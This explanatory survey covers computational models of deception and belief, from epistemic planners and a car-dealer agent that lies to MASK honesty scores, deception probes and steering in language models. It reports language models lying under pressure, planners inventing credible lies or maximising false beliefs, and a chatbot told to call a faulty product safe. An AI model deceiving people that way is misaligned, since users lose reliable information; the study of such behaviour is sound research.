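Suppose a nurse, a doctor (b) and a patient's employer (c) are standing round the patient's bed. Let p be "the patient is allergic to penicillin". It is true in the actual world w1 and false in w2, and none of the three knows which world is actual. The nurse wants the doctor to know p and the employer not to. She has three actions:

- She can read the chart that hangs on the bed. She then learns whether p is true, and the others see her reading.
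- She can take the doctor to the office and leave the employer at the bed.
- Once she has read the chart, she can say what is in it. Everyone within earshot learns this, and an employer left at the bed knows only that the other two are discussing it.

The table shows each person's links from w1 as she carries out the plan:

| After this step | Nurse | Doctor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | w1 and w2 | w1 and w2 | w1 and w2 |
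| Read the chart | w1 | w1 and w2 | w1 and w2 |
| Go to the office | w1 | w1 and w2 | w1 and w2 |
| Say what is in the chart | w1 | w1 | w1 and w2 |

Of the 27 possible sequences of three actions, only this one reaches the goal. If the nurse speaks at the bedside, the employer learns about the allergy and no later action can undo that. Like sensing, going to the office is useful only for what it makes possible later. The plan would fail if the employer also had to remain unaware that the doctor knows *whether* the patient is allergic. The nurse would then need a way to tell the doctor without the employer noticing.

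Now suppose the goal is for the employer to believe that the patient has *no* allergy, and the nurse may say things she disbelieves. At the start, everyone knows that she hasn't read the chart, so the employer wouldn't take her to be sincere. The planner would therefore have her read the chart in front of him and then lie. She reads it only to make the lie credible, a trick that nobody programmed. Requiring speakers to believe what they say would block this plan, but not half-truths. To prevent those, the programmer would also have to restrict the goals or check what the hearers believe at the end.

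### What a deceiver has to represent

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a deceiver that chooses its answers in this way. They programmed it in Jason, a language for agents with explicit beliefs and goals. In their example, a car dealer named Donald wants a customer, Ivan, to conclude that he should buy a BMW. Donald believes the car is unsafe, and Ivan asks whether it is safe.

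Donald needs a model of Ivan's mind as well as his own beliefs and goal. He must know that Ivan has no opinion yet about the car's safety and that Ivan would decide to buy the car if he thought it safe. Donald then adds each possible answer to his model of Ivan's beliefs and checks whether "buy the BMW" follows, which it does only for "it's safe".

Donald is unsure whether Ivan will believe him, so he estimates his chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at reading that trust, and his confidence in his model of Ivan. A reckless Donald lies if the result is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. A credulous Ivan believes the answer if his trust in Donald is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one only if it is at least 0.75. Otherwise, Ivan believes the opposite.

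With all three numbers at 0.8, the estimate is their product, about 0.51. A reckless Donald lies, and even a sceptical Ivan believes him and decides to buy. A cautious Donald would tell the truth, even if all three numbers were 0.9, because their product would still be only 0.73. He is cautious because he fears being caught, not because he follows a moral rule.

Sarkadi and colleagues worked through every combination of these profiles and ranges of values. They stress a result they call "unintended deception". If Ivan's trust is 0.4, a cautious Donald estimates his chance of success at 0.26 and truthfully says that the car is unsafe. A sceptical Ivan takes this for a lie, concludes that the car is safe and decides to buy it. Sarkadi and colleagues infer that scepticism can harm the sceptic.

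This follows from the rule that a distrustful hearer believes the opposite. A hearer who ignored a distrusted answer would stay unsure about the car. The same thing happens to a credulous Ivan whose trust is below 0.25, so scepticism makes it more common but isn't required. "Deception" is an odd name for it, because the paper defines deception as an intention, and here Donald has decided to be honest. A cleverer Donald could tell the truth *in order to* be disbelieved, like Pavel on the train to Pinsk, but he would need to reason about what Ivan thinks of him, which the model leaves out.

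Jason stores beliefs in a belief base, which can include beliefs about another agent's beliefs. It can also record that Ivan believes neither p nor ¬p, so it avoids the closed-world problem in Icard and colleagues' framework. However, under one of its rules, an agent that is told something assumes the speaker believes it. This is reasonable among cooperative agents, but here it would lead Ivan to record that Donald thinks the car is safe.

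### A robot that does not ask what people intend

People can also deceive machines. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, imagines a robot with a single moral rule, which is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody else, and the operator wants it knocked down. Briggs improves the robot after each failure:

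| Version of the robot | What happens |
|---|---|
| Refuses direct orders to knock down the red tower | The operator points it at the tower and tells it to go straight |
| Also works out where its movements lead, but believes whatever it hears | The operator says that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green |
| Trusts its sensors over the operator | The operator says that the owner has given him the tower |
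| Believes nothing the operator says after an unethical order | Honest users who mix up the towers can't explain their mistake, and the robot stops cooperating |

The first three versions knock the tower down, and the fourth is too suspicious to be useful. The moral rule is the same in all four and causes none of these failures. The robot either applies it correctly to wrong information or can't tell a mistaken user from a malicious one.

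Briggs's remedy is for the robot to ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the order would destroy the red tower and still wants it carried out. If told to go straight, the robot would reply that this would knock down the red tower. A forgetful user would apologise, while a user who insisted would reveal a bad intention. An operator can lie in answer to these questions too, and Briggs doesn't claim to have solved that problem. But asking would fix the fourth version's trouble with honest users, and it would make a dishonest operator commit to a definite claim that somebody could later check.

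### False beliefs that nobody intended

An agent can mislead people without saying anything or wanting to deceive. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, define an epistemic side effect as a change in what agents know or believe that was not an explicit part of the actor's objective. For example, a robot that moves the plates to a different cupboard while tidying leaves their owner with a false belief about where they are. Side effects can also leave people ignorant, or give them true beliefs that do harm, as when someone finds out about their own surprise party.

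Their remedy changes what the robot learns to aim for. When the robot finishes its task, it gets an extra reward that depends on how well a human could then do *their* task, given what the human has seen. They tested this in a simulated kitchen against an ordinary robot and one that considers the human but assumes that the human sees everything. The numbers are the human's losses, mostly from extra steps or injury:

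| What the human faces | Ordinary robot | Assumes the human sees everything | Considers what the human has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs dishes from a cupboard | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs utensils from a cupboard | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Needs dishes but looks in only one cupboard | never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor, with a warning sign in the robot's path | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Expired food in a cupboard the robot opened | −8 | −8 | 0 |

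The third robot puts everything back where the human expects it and walks round the sign instead of knocking it over. These demonstrations are small, and Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human strategies by hand, so the robot had a good idea of how the human would behave.

In the last case, the human would see the food but not that it had expired, and would eat it and fall ill. The robot prevents this by closing the cupboard. A warning would have been more honest, but the robot has no action for giving one. The method rewards whatever helps the human do well, so it rewards concealment as much as honesty if both help equally. It also does not penalise a false belief that does not leave the human worse off, as Klassen and colleagues acknowledge. Mr Smith's belief that the robot Jonas will go to the junkyard would therefore not count as a harm, just as it did not for the hedonist. Penalising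 such beliefs directly would require the robot to represent what the human believes.

### No program can always tell whether a plan exists

In planning with explicit beliefs, the plan existence problem is to decide whether any sequence of the available actions reaches the goal. This problem is undecidable in general, which means that no program can solve it correctly in every case.

*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026, preprint) shows that no program can always tell whether a plan exists, even when actions change no physical facts and their preconditions contain no beliefs about beliefs. The proof covers two or more agents and uses a puzzle about blocks, each with one string of digits above another. Suppose there are three kinds of block: 1 over 101, 10 over 00, and 011 over 11. The task is to line up blocks, using each kind as often as needed, so that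 the top and bottom rows read the same. The order first, third, second, third gives 101110011 in both rows. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no program can tell, for every set of blocks, whether a solution exists.

Achilleos turns each kind of block into an action that extends two chains of worlds, one for each row. Other actions remove the last world from both chains if their digits match, and the goal is to remove everything. A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could always determine whether a plan exists could also determine whether the puzzle is solvable.

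This matters for honesty because a truthful announcement requires that the speaker believe φ, which is a precondition about belief. Planning under rules of sincerity therefore belongs to the class of problems that Achilleos studied, though many problems in that class, including the nurse's, are still easy. A program that tries shorter sequences of actions before longer ones will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. It may therefore be unable to apply a rule such as "lie only if no honest plan would work", because it would have to show that no such plan exists. Sakama and colleagues' maxims, which permit a lie only when milder dishonesty would fail, have the same problem.

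Restricting the problem can make it decidable. The restrictions in the table come from Thomas Bolander's *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) by Burigana, Felli and colleagues, and a work by Achilleos.

| Restriction | Difficulty | What the programmer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions mention only facts, not beliefs | decidable, but the known bound grows steeply with the nesting in the goal | requiring speakers to believe what they say |
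| The same, and no action changes a fact | PSPACE-complete | also physical steps such as going to the office |
| The same, with only simple actions such as public and private announcements | NP-complete | also most other ways of sharing information |
| No two events in an action can happen at the same world | decidable | messages that others don't notice |
| If a knows that b knows something, b knows that a knows it | decidable | secretly knowing what someone else knows |
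| One agent with S5 knowledge, and no action changes a fact | NP-complete | hearers |
| Plans have a maximum length | decidable | longer plans |

NP-complete problems can take exponential time with every known method, and PSPACE-complete ones are thought to be harder still. The fifth restriction, commutativity, comes from Burigana and colleagues. It would rule out a case in which a crime boss knows that one of his men is an informant and hides this from him. The man knows that he is an informant, and the boss knows that he knows, so by commutativity the man would know that the boss knows. For a moral program, a maximum plan length seems the least damaging restriction. The program could then report that no honest plan of up to ten steps exists, which it can check, rather than that no honest plan exists at all.

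### Worlds multiply with every message

Even decidable problems can be too large to solve. Suppose the host texts n neighbours, one at a time, to tell them that his friend is in the house. Each text doubles the number of copies of w1 but leaves a single w2, so after n texts there are 2ⁿ + 1 worlds.

Solvers reduce this number by dropping worlds that no chain of links from the actual world reaches and merging worlds that no formula can tell apart. How much this helps depends on what people suspect:

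| Texts sent | Worlds left if nobody suspects that others got a text | Worlds left if everybody suspects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 13 | 1,025 |
| 20 | 23 | 1,048,577 |

The last column has a separate world for every group of neighbours who might know. None of these worlds is redundant, so the solver has to keep them all.

The number of possible plans also grows with their length. With ten actions available at each step, there are 10²⁵ sequences of 25 steps. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, tried to search these more selectively. Their solver, `deep`, uses a neural network trained on solved problems to estimate how far a possible-worlds model is from the goal, and explores the most promising models first.

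They tested it on 66 new problems from standard benchmarks, with a limit of ten minutes each. On the problems that both methods solved, the network cut the typical number of models examined from 242 to 64, but the typical time stayed at about one second because consulting the network is slow. The search solved 61 problems without the network and 59 with it. Briglia and colleagues expect better engineering to make the network faster.

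### Limiting beliefs about beliefs

Another approach is to translate the problem into classical planning, where a state is a list of facts and researchers have improved the solvers for decades. Christian Muise and colleagues developed a translation, RP-MEP, that treats each statement about belief as an ordinary fact. "The doctor believes p" becomes one fact and "the employer believes that the doctor believes p" becomes another. The translation also adds effects to the actions to keep the list consistent.

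The list must be finite, so the programmer has to cap the nesting depth, which is the number of belief operators inside one another. Each agent can either believe a statement or merely consider it possible, so with four agents each level has eight times as many statements as the one before. Ten facts and their negations give 180 statements up to depth 1, 1,460 up to depth 2 and 11,700 up to depth 3, before removing duplicates. An ordinary lie needs little nesting, but the crime boss wants his man to believe that the boss believes there are no informants, which is depth 2. If the boss also reasons about whether this has worked, the depth is 3.

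The translation also excludes "or". It can express that the doctor believes p, but not that the employer believes the doctor knows whether p, because "knows whether p" means "believes p or believes ¬p".

In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith used this translation to add goals that are desirable but not compulsory, such as giving agents as many true beliefs as possible. In one test, eight agents each had a secret that they could announce. The compulsory goal alone took seven steps. When the planner also tried to spread true beliefs, it found a 32-step plan that achieved 60 of a possible 64. This method counts false beliefs directly, which the kitchen robot couldn't do. But the same planner can also maximise false beliefs if given that preference, and in another run it produced 52 of them.

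### Hearers who miss nothing

Agents in S5 and KD45 believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, a property called logical omniscience. Such an agent who knew the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win.

A planner that assumes its hearers work out everything that follows from what they know can make two kinds of mistake. It may fail to warn a doctor that a drug is dangerous for a patient, because the danger follows from facts the doctor already has. It may also refuse to share something harmless because a hearer could deduce a secret from it after a thousand steps of reasoning.

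A belief base avoids this by letting agents make only the inferences on a list. Ivan concludes that he should buy the car because Donald's model of him contains that inference. But if the programmer forgets that a clerk can recognise an illness from the name of a drug, the planner will treat mentioning the drug as safe. The translation to classical planning has a similar gap. It has no "or", so it can't express "p implies q", which means "not p, or q". The programmer has to write the clerk's inference into the effects of the action that mentions the drug.

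The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Possible worlds (`deep`) | Belief base (Jason) | Classical planning (RP-MEP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about beliefs | any depth | one other agent's beliefs in the car example | up to a fixed depth |
| "He's in the garden or the cellar" | yes | only through extra rules | no |
| What hearers infer | every consequence | what the listed rules allow | what the action effects specify |
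| Published times | about 1 second for a typical solved problem; 61 of 66 solved within 10 minutes | none for the car example | 0.4 to 45 seconds for nine problems at depth 1 |

The times come from different computers and mostly different problems, so they don't show which approach is faster. The classical planning times also leave out the translation, which took up to 5.5 seconds, and the optional preferences, which raised the longest time to about a minute. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith report that this method scales poorly with the depth of nested beliefs. Most cases in computational ethics so far involve few people and few levels of belief, so either solver should be fast enough for them.

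### Who notices, and what they believed before

Every action also needs rules about who notices it. If each of four bystanders may hear a remark, see only that somebody is speaking, or miss it, there are 81 combinations, each with different effects on what people believe about one another. *E-PDDL* (2021), which proposes a common language for epistemic planning problems, criticises an earlier language for making the programmer write out every effect of every action.

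A general rule such as "everyone in the same room hears" is shorter, and the solver can work out its effects. But any such rule will have exceptions. If the office door is open, the employer outside hears about the allergy, while the nurse's program still reports that the secret is safe. A programmer could allow for people who *might* be listening, but this adds the kind of suspicion that makes the number of worlds grow rapidly.

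Finally, somebody has to supply each agent's initial beliefs. The nurse's plan depends on the employer not having read the chart before she arrived. Sarkadi and colleagues leave others to work out how much Ivan trusts Donald. A program could ask people what they believe, as Briggs suggests, but some will lie.

The program could also infer people's beliefs from what they do. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith suggest learning a human's values with inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that estimates what someone wants from their behaviour. But people's actions depend on both what they want and what they believe. If someone opens the left-hand cupboard, the program can't determine from that action alone whether they want a plate and think the plates are there, or want a glass and know the glasses are there.

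## Working out what a language model believes

We can't infer people's beliefs from their actions unless we know what they want. The same problem arises with language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict the next token (roughly, the next word). The logics of belief take B_a p as given, and Icard and colleagues' program reads the speaker's beliefs from a list that a programmer wrote. A language model contains no such list, so when it says something false, we have to work out what it believes before we can tell whether it is lying or mistaken. Researchers have tried to infer a model's beliefs from its choices, from its answers when it has no reason to lie, and from its internal computations.

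### Inferring belief from choices

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined belief, intention and deception purely by how a system acts. They used structural causal games, which are diagrams that link chance events, decisions and payoffs with arrows showing what influences what. Each player's payoffs are part of the game, so we know what the players want. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definitions roughly as follows:

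- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.
- An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, it would be willing to switch.
- S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ.

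They illustrate these with a war game. Army S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, then army T sees this and decides whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone. S scores 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

In the equilibrium they study, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S would score 1 by retreating, because T would attack, but it scores 2 by defending. T can't do better either. After seeing S defend, T still thinks S is strong with probability 0.9, so it expects 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking.

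Suppose S is weak and defends. T holds back, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong. S also intends T to hold back, because if T were never going to attack, a weak S would retreat and score 3. Since S doesn't believe that it is strong, it has deceived T.

Oddly, the definition of belief implies that S has no belief about its own strength, which it has just observed. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so it would have acted the same way if it had observed the opposite. Likewise, a host who would tell the murderer "he isn't here" wherever his friend was has no belief, by this definition, about whether his friend is there. The definition of deception still covers him because it only requires that he not believe what he says. But we can't show that he lied, since lying requires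 him to believe the statement is false. To find out what he believes, we would have to look at another choice that depends on that belief, such as whether he blocks the stairs.

Sahbane and colleagues used the definitions to train agents that don't deceive. Their "shield" checks a policy in every possible situation and rejects it if it deceives in any of them. They compared the shield with training S as if it had no influence on T's decision. Both methods made S honest in the war game. In a second game, S could score only by passing useful information to T. The agent trained as if it had no influence learned nothing, while the shielded agent learned the best honest policy. Each player had only one move in these games, and the check requires a complete diagram with known payoffs. It is hard to see what the diagram or the payoffs would be for a chatbot's conversations.

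### Asking neutrally, then applying pressure

Economists can pay people in a way that makes honest reports of their beliefs the most profitable. Suppose someone reports a probability x that it will rain, and we pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² if it doesn't. A person who thinks rain is 80 per cent likely can expect 84 cents for reporting 0.8, but only 80 cents for reporting 1. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work for language models, which can't receive the money and might not care about it if they could.

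Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, instead ask the model a question when it has no obvious reason to lie, and then see whether it contradicts its answer under pressure. Each of their 1,500 examples has a statement with a known true answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. It also has a "pressure prompt", written by a person, that gives the model a reason to say something false. In one type of example, a company's instructions tell the model a fact in private and encourage it to tell the customer something else. Other types ask it to continue a misleading draft, invent statistics or write disinformation. The test has four steps:

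1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record what it says.
2. Ask it the factual question three times without pressure. If the answers differ, it has no belief.
3. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, also ask two related questions. If those answers don't fit the first, it has no belief.
4. Have another language model reduce each reply to a definite answer, then compare the answer under pressure with the belief.

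A contradiction counts as a lie, and a vague reply or a refusal counts as evasion. The automated labels agreed with human labels 86.4 per cent of the time on a set of 150 examples.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. No model in their main comparison was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, because the models often evaded the question or had no stable belief. When they later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels 83.6 per cent of the time.

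Larger models knew more but were no more honest. Across 27 models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the computing power used in training, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. For honesty, the correlation was −0.60. In a footnote to a forum post about *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

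Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, and a model can't lie without a belief. Suppose two models each assert the false answer under pressure in 60 of 100 examples. The first has a stable belief in every example, so it lies 60 times and scores 40 per cent. The second has a stable belief in only half of them. If its false answers are spread evenly between examples with and without a stable belief, it lies 30 times and scores 70 per cent for the same behaviour. Larger models have stable beliefs more often, so this scoring favours smaller ones. The correlation is still negative under other scoring rules, though somewhat weaker.

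The "no belief" category avoids the closed-world problem in Icard and colleagues' framework, because it doesn't treat ignorance as disbelief. But a model that confidently invents a statistic it knows nothing about is bullshitting, and MASK counts this in favour of its honesty. MASK also doesn't cover withholding information, and it can't detect a falsehood that the model tells consistently. If developers trained a model always to deny some fault in their product, it would deny the fault both when asked neutrally and under pressure, so MASK would record the denial as the model's belief and classify it as honest.

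### Scores from 2026, and when a reply is an assertion

More recent results vary widely, partly because developers have changed the scoring:

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | modified MASK | 43% dishonest |
| Grok 4.20 | modified MASK | 27% dishonest |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% dishonest |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% dishonest |
| Code World Model | MASK, normalised score | about 45% honest |
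| gpt-oss-120b | MASK, normalised score | 88.3% honest |

The first two figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the next two from the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's new name, SpaceXAI, and the last two from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Scale Labs' leaderboard for *MASK* uses 500 unpublished examples, and its top honesty scores are about 96 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95 per cent, while one version of DeepSeek V3 scores 45 per cent.

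One researcher's preview, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, describes tests of seven newer models. Like earlier models, most were highly accurate but not correspondingly honest. Two were among the most accurate and also much more honest than expected for their size. The preview gives no figures or model names, but if the result holds up, low honesty isn't inevitable in large models.

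MASK-Rectified no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role, so the drop from 27 per cent to about 1 per cent in the Grok figures doesn't measure how much more honest the models became. Ren and colleagues had not checked for an intention to deceive, and relied instead on choosing situations in which somebody would plausibly be misled. The new rule is meant to separate lies from performances, whereas BIC couldn't distinguish the student's denial from a joke.

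Whether the exemption is fair depends on what the hearer knows. An actor isn't lying, because the audience knows it is watching a play. But a customer can't see the instructions telling a chatbot to play an enthusiastic salesman, and may believe everything it claims. If the grader excuses the reply because the *model* knows it is playing a role, it excuses some replies that deceive people.

A similar question is whether a model asserts a falsehood when it continues a user's draft. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests an automated detector on MASK examples where the user asks the model to continue a text containing a falsehood. Of the detector's 13 false alarms, 11 were cases the reference judge had marked as "no commitment". In one, the model continued a draft that wrongly credits George Washington Carver with inventing peanut butter. The detector counted this as asserting the claim, while the judge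 treated it as only helping with someone else's text.

The detector also had trouble with evasive replies on another benchmark, DeceptionBench. When the researchers showed it the model's deceptive goal, its score for ranking deceptive replies above honest ones rose from 0.926 to 0.976, where 1 is perfect. Adding the true answer then raised the score by only 0.003. This fits Sakama and colleagues' formula for withholding, which depends on the speaker's intent and not on whether the speaker says anything false.

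A change in what counts as a lie could decide whether a model meets a developer's limit on dishonesty. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set itself a limit of 50 per cent dishonesty on MASK, and soon afterwards released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. The company replied that it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

A low lie rate also doesn't mean that a model is bad at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK honesty scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception. GPT-5 had a high honesty score but won about as often as the average model. The paper doesn't claim that one measure predicts the other, because it compares so few models.

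Some evidence suggests that models keep track of the truth while arguing against it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measures how likely a model thinks it is that its answer is true and how confidently it would defend that answer. In one condition that called for false answers to MASK questions, three models rated the probability that their deceptive answers were true at 0.06 to 0.09 on average, but their confidence in defending them at 0.29 to 0.35. The models report these ratings themselves, so the ratings have the same weakness as answers to the neutral questions.

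### Reading beliefs from the inside

Herrmann and Levinstein argue for looking inside the model instead. We can't do this easily with people, but researchers can record every number that a language model computes and can change any of them. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a small separate program that takes some of the activations and estimates a property of the text, such as whether it is true or deceptive. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

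```
P(deceptive)  =  σ( w·h + b )
```

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. With only two activations, 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −1, and b = 0, the total would be 2 and the probability about 0.88. Real models have thousands of activations at each step.

A probe for *truth* learns from true and false statements, and could supply the missing belief to compare with what the model says. A probe for *deception* learns from honest and dishonest replies and does not require this comparison. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes on arguments generated by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters. Their accuracy was 70 to 80 per cent on models of more than 7 billion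 parameters, and over 90 per cent on versions trained to reason step by step.

Boxo and colleagues also found between 20 and nearly 100 patterns, depending on the model, that a probe could use to detect deception. They did this by repeatedly training a probe, removing the pattern it relied on from the activations, and training another on what was left. A probe can therefore succeed without having found *the* representation of deception. Some of the patterns may reflect the style or wording of deceptive arguments, which could differ in another setting.

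A probe can fail on statements unlike those in its training data, such as negations. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" did much worse on negated ones. To see why this could happen, let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. If all the training statements are ordinary, p is always +1, so t and t × p are always equal. A probe that learns t × p instead of t will classify the training statements correctly but get every negated statement wrong. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares simple and complex probes, including one designed to separate truth from negation.

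Role-play also makes it harder to identify what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight existing probes on models playing characters who hold false beliefs, and warns that probes can fail in role-play and rely on spurious correlations. Suppose a model plays someone who thinks the earth is flat and says that it is flat. The statement is sincere for the character but contradicts what the model would say by default. A probe could reasonably track either the character's belief or the model's default view, so its developers need to decide which one they want. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) looks for directions in the activations that correspond to knowledge and to the persona.

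For one of the eight probes, developers ask the model a follow-up question, "Did you lie?", and train the probe on the activations from its answer, using almost 130,000 responses. A variant in *Beyond Liars' Bench* fills in the answer "No" for the model, so the probe cannot rely on a confession. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for building separate detectors for particular kinds of deception, which would make it harder to treat any one detector as a general measure of what a model believes.

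### When a pattern counts as a belief

Even a probe that worked on every test might be reading something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | it is mostly right about things the model is well placed to know | it marks "Paris is in France" as false |
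| Coherence | it fits together logically | it marks a statement and its negation as true |
| Uniformity | it works the same way across subjects | it works for geography but not for medicine |
| Use | the model relies on it when choosing what to say | changing it has no effect on the output |

Coherence in this sense is much weaker than the logical omniscience of S5 and KD45.

Ordinary probing can't check the criterion of use, because a probe only shows that information is present. To check use, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does this with Llama-3.3-70B. Pushing the model's activations in an "honest" direction raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent, depending on the method. The direction clearly affects what the model says,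 but it seems to represent *behaving honestly* more than any particular belief. The gains were also smaller for fabricated statistics than for known facts.

### Testing models with epistemic logic

A model that intends to deceive someone also has to represent what that person believes. Dynamic epistemic logic is useful for testing this because a program can use it to generate stories along with the correct answers about what each character believes. In 2023, Damien Sileo and Antoine Lernould tested models on puzzles generated this way and found that making models larger didn't reliably raise their scores above chance, although GPT-4 did better.

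*DEL-ToM* (2025) uses dynamic epistemic logic to help a language model track what the characters in a story believe. The language model writes several accounts of how each character's beliefs change. A second model, trained on examples from a simulator of the logic, scores each step, and the system keeps the account with the best score. This takes more computing time but leaves a record that people can check. The division of work is also sensible, because the language model can process ordinary prose, which the logic can't, and the logic supplies the rules for updating beliefs.

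Earlier findings on how well models handle nested beliefs (what one person thinks another person believes, and so on) are hard to reconcile. Yufan Wu and colleagues reported in 2023 that models did worse as questions added more levels of nesting. A year later, Winnie Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than adults on questions with six levels. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

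*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) suggests that the depth of a question does not reliably indicate how difficult it is. Suppose a nurse, a doctor and an employer all watch somebody put a chart on the bed. "Where does the nurse think the doctor thinks the employer thinks the chart is?" has three levels, but a model that ignored the nesting would still answer correctly, because the answer is the same as for "Where is the chart?"

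Now suppose the employer leaves the room and the doctor moves the chart to a drawer. The employer sees this through a glass door, but the doctor doesn't notice the employer watching. The employer thinks the chart is in the drawer, while the doctor thinks the employer thinks it is on the bed. A question about the doctor's view has only two levels of belief, but answering it requires keeping track of who saw what. *Beyond Belief Nesting* therefore counts how many separate events a story needs to support the levels in the question. A high score on stories that need several events would be better evidence that a model can represent a hearer's beliefs, but it wouldn't show what the model itself believes.

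### Whether a language model believes anything

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model. Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller object that a system trained only on text has no contact with the things the words are about and no intention to communicate. On this view, a chatbot that says the clinic is open when it is closed is neither lying nor mistaken, because it isn't claiming anything.

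Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people came to track the truth because this helped them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because it helps to predict text. This shows only that models *could* have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that research may find nothing that meets their criteria. They set aside the objections about reference and communication, but note that other philosophers have answered them. For example, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model can refer to things through the way people use words, much as we can refer to Aristotle without having met him.

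A weaker notion of belief may be enough for judging honesty. Ren and colleagues take no position on whether models believe things as humans do. They count a consistent answer as a belief, and describe a belief as something that also guides other answers. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the French capital. If a chatbot tells a patient that a clinic is open on Monday, but reliably says in other conversations that it is shut on Mondays and plans appointments around this, it is misreporting what it believes in this sense, not repeating an old timetable. The distinction is useful whether or not the chatbot has an inner life, because its developers would need to correct the information if the timetable were old, but change what causes the misreporting if it were not.

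The thinner notion could also supply the list of beliefs that Icard and colleagues' program needs. But the list would have to come from questioning the model in a particular way, and a different persona or wording might produce a different list.

Functional belief helps less in deciding who is to blame. Suppose a company privately tells its chatbot that a product is faulty and instructs it to say that the product is safe. The chatbot's reply can count as a lie under Ren and colleagues' test, and that result shows that missing information didn't cause the deception. The people who wrote the instruction also knew about the fault and wanted customers to believe there was none, so they meet the traditional conditions for intending to deceive, whether or not the chatbot has a mind.
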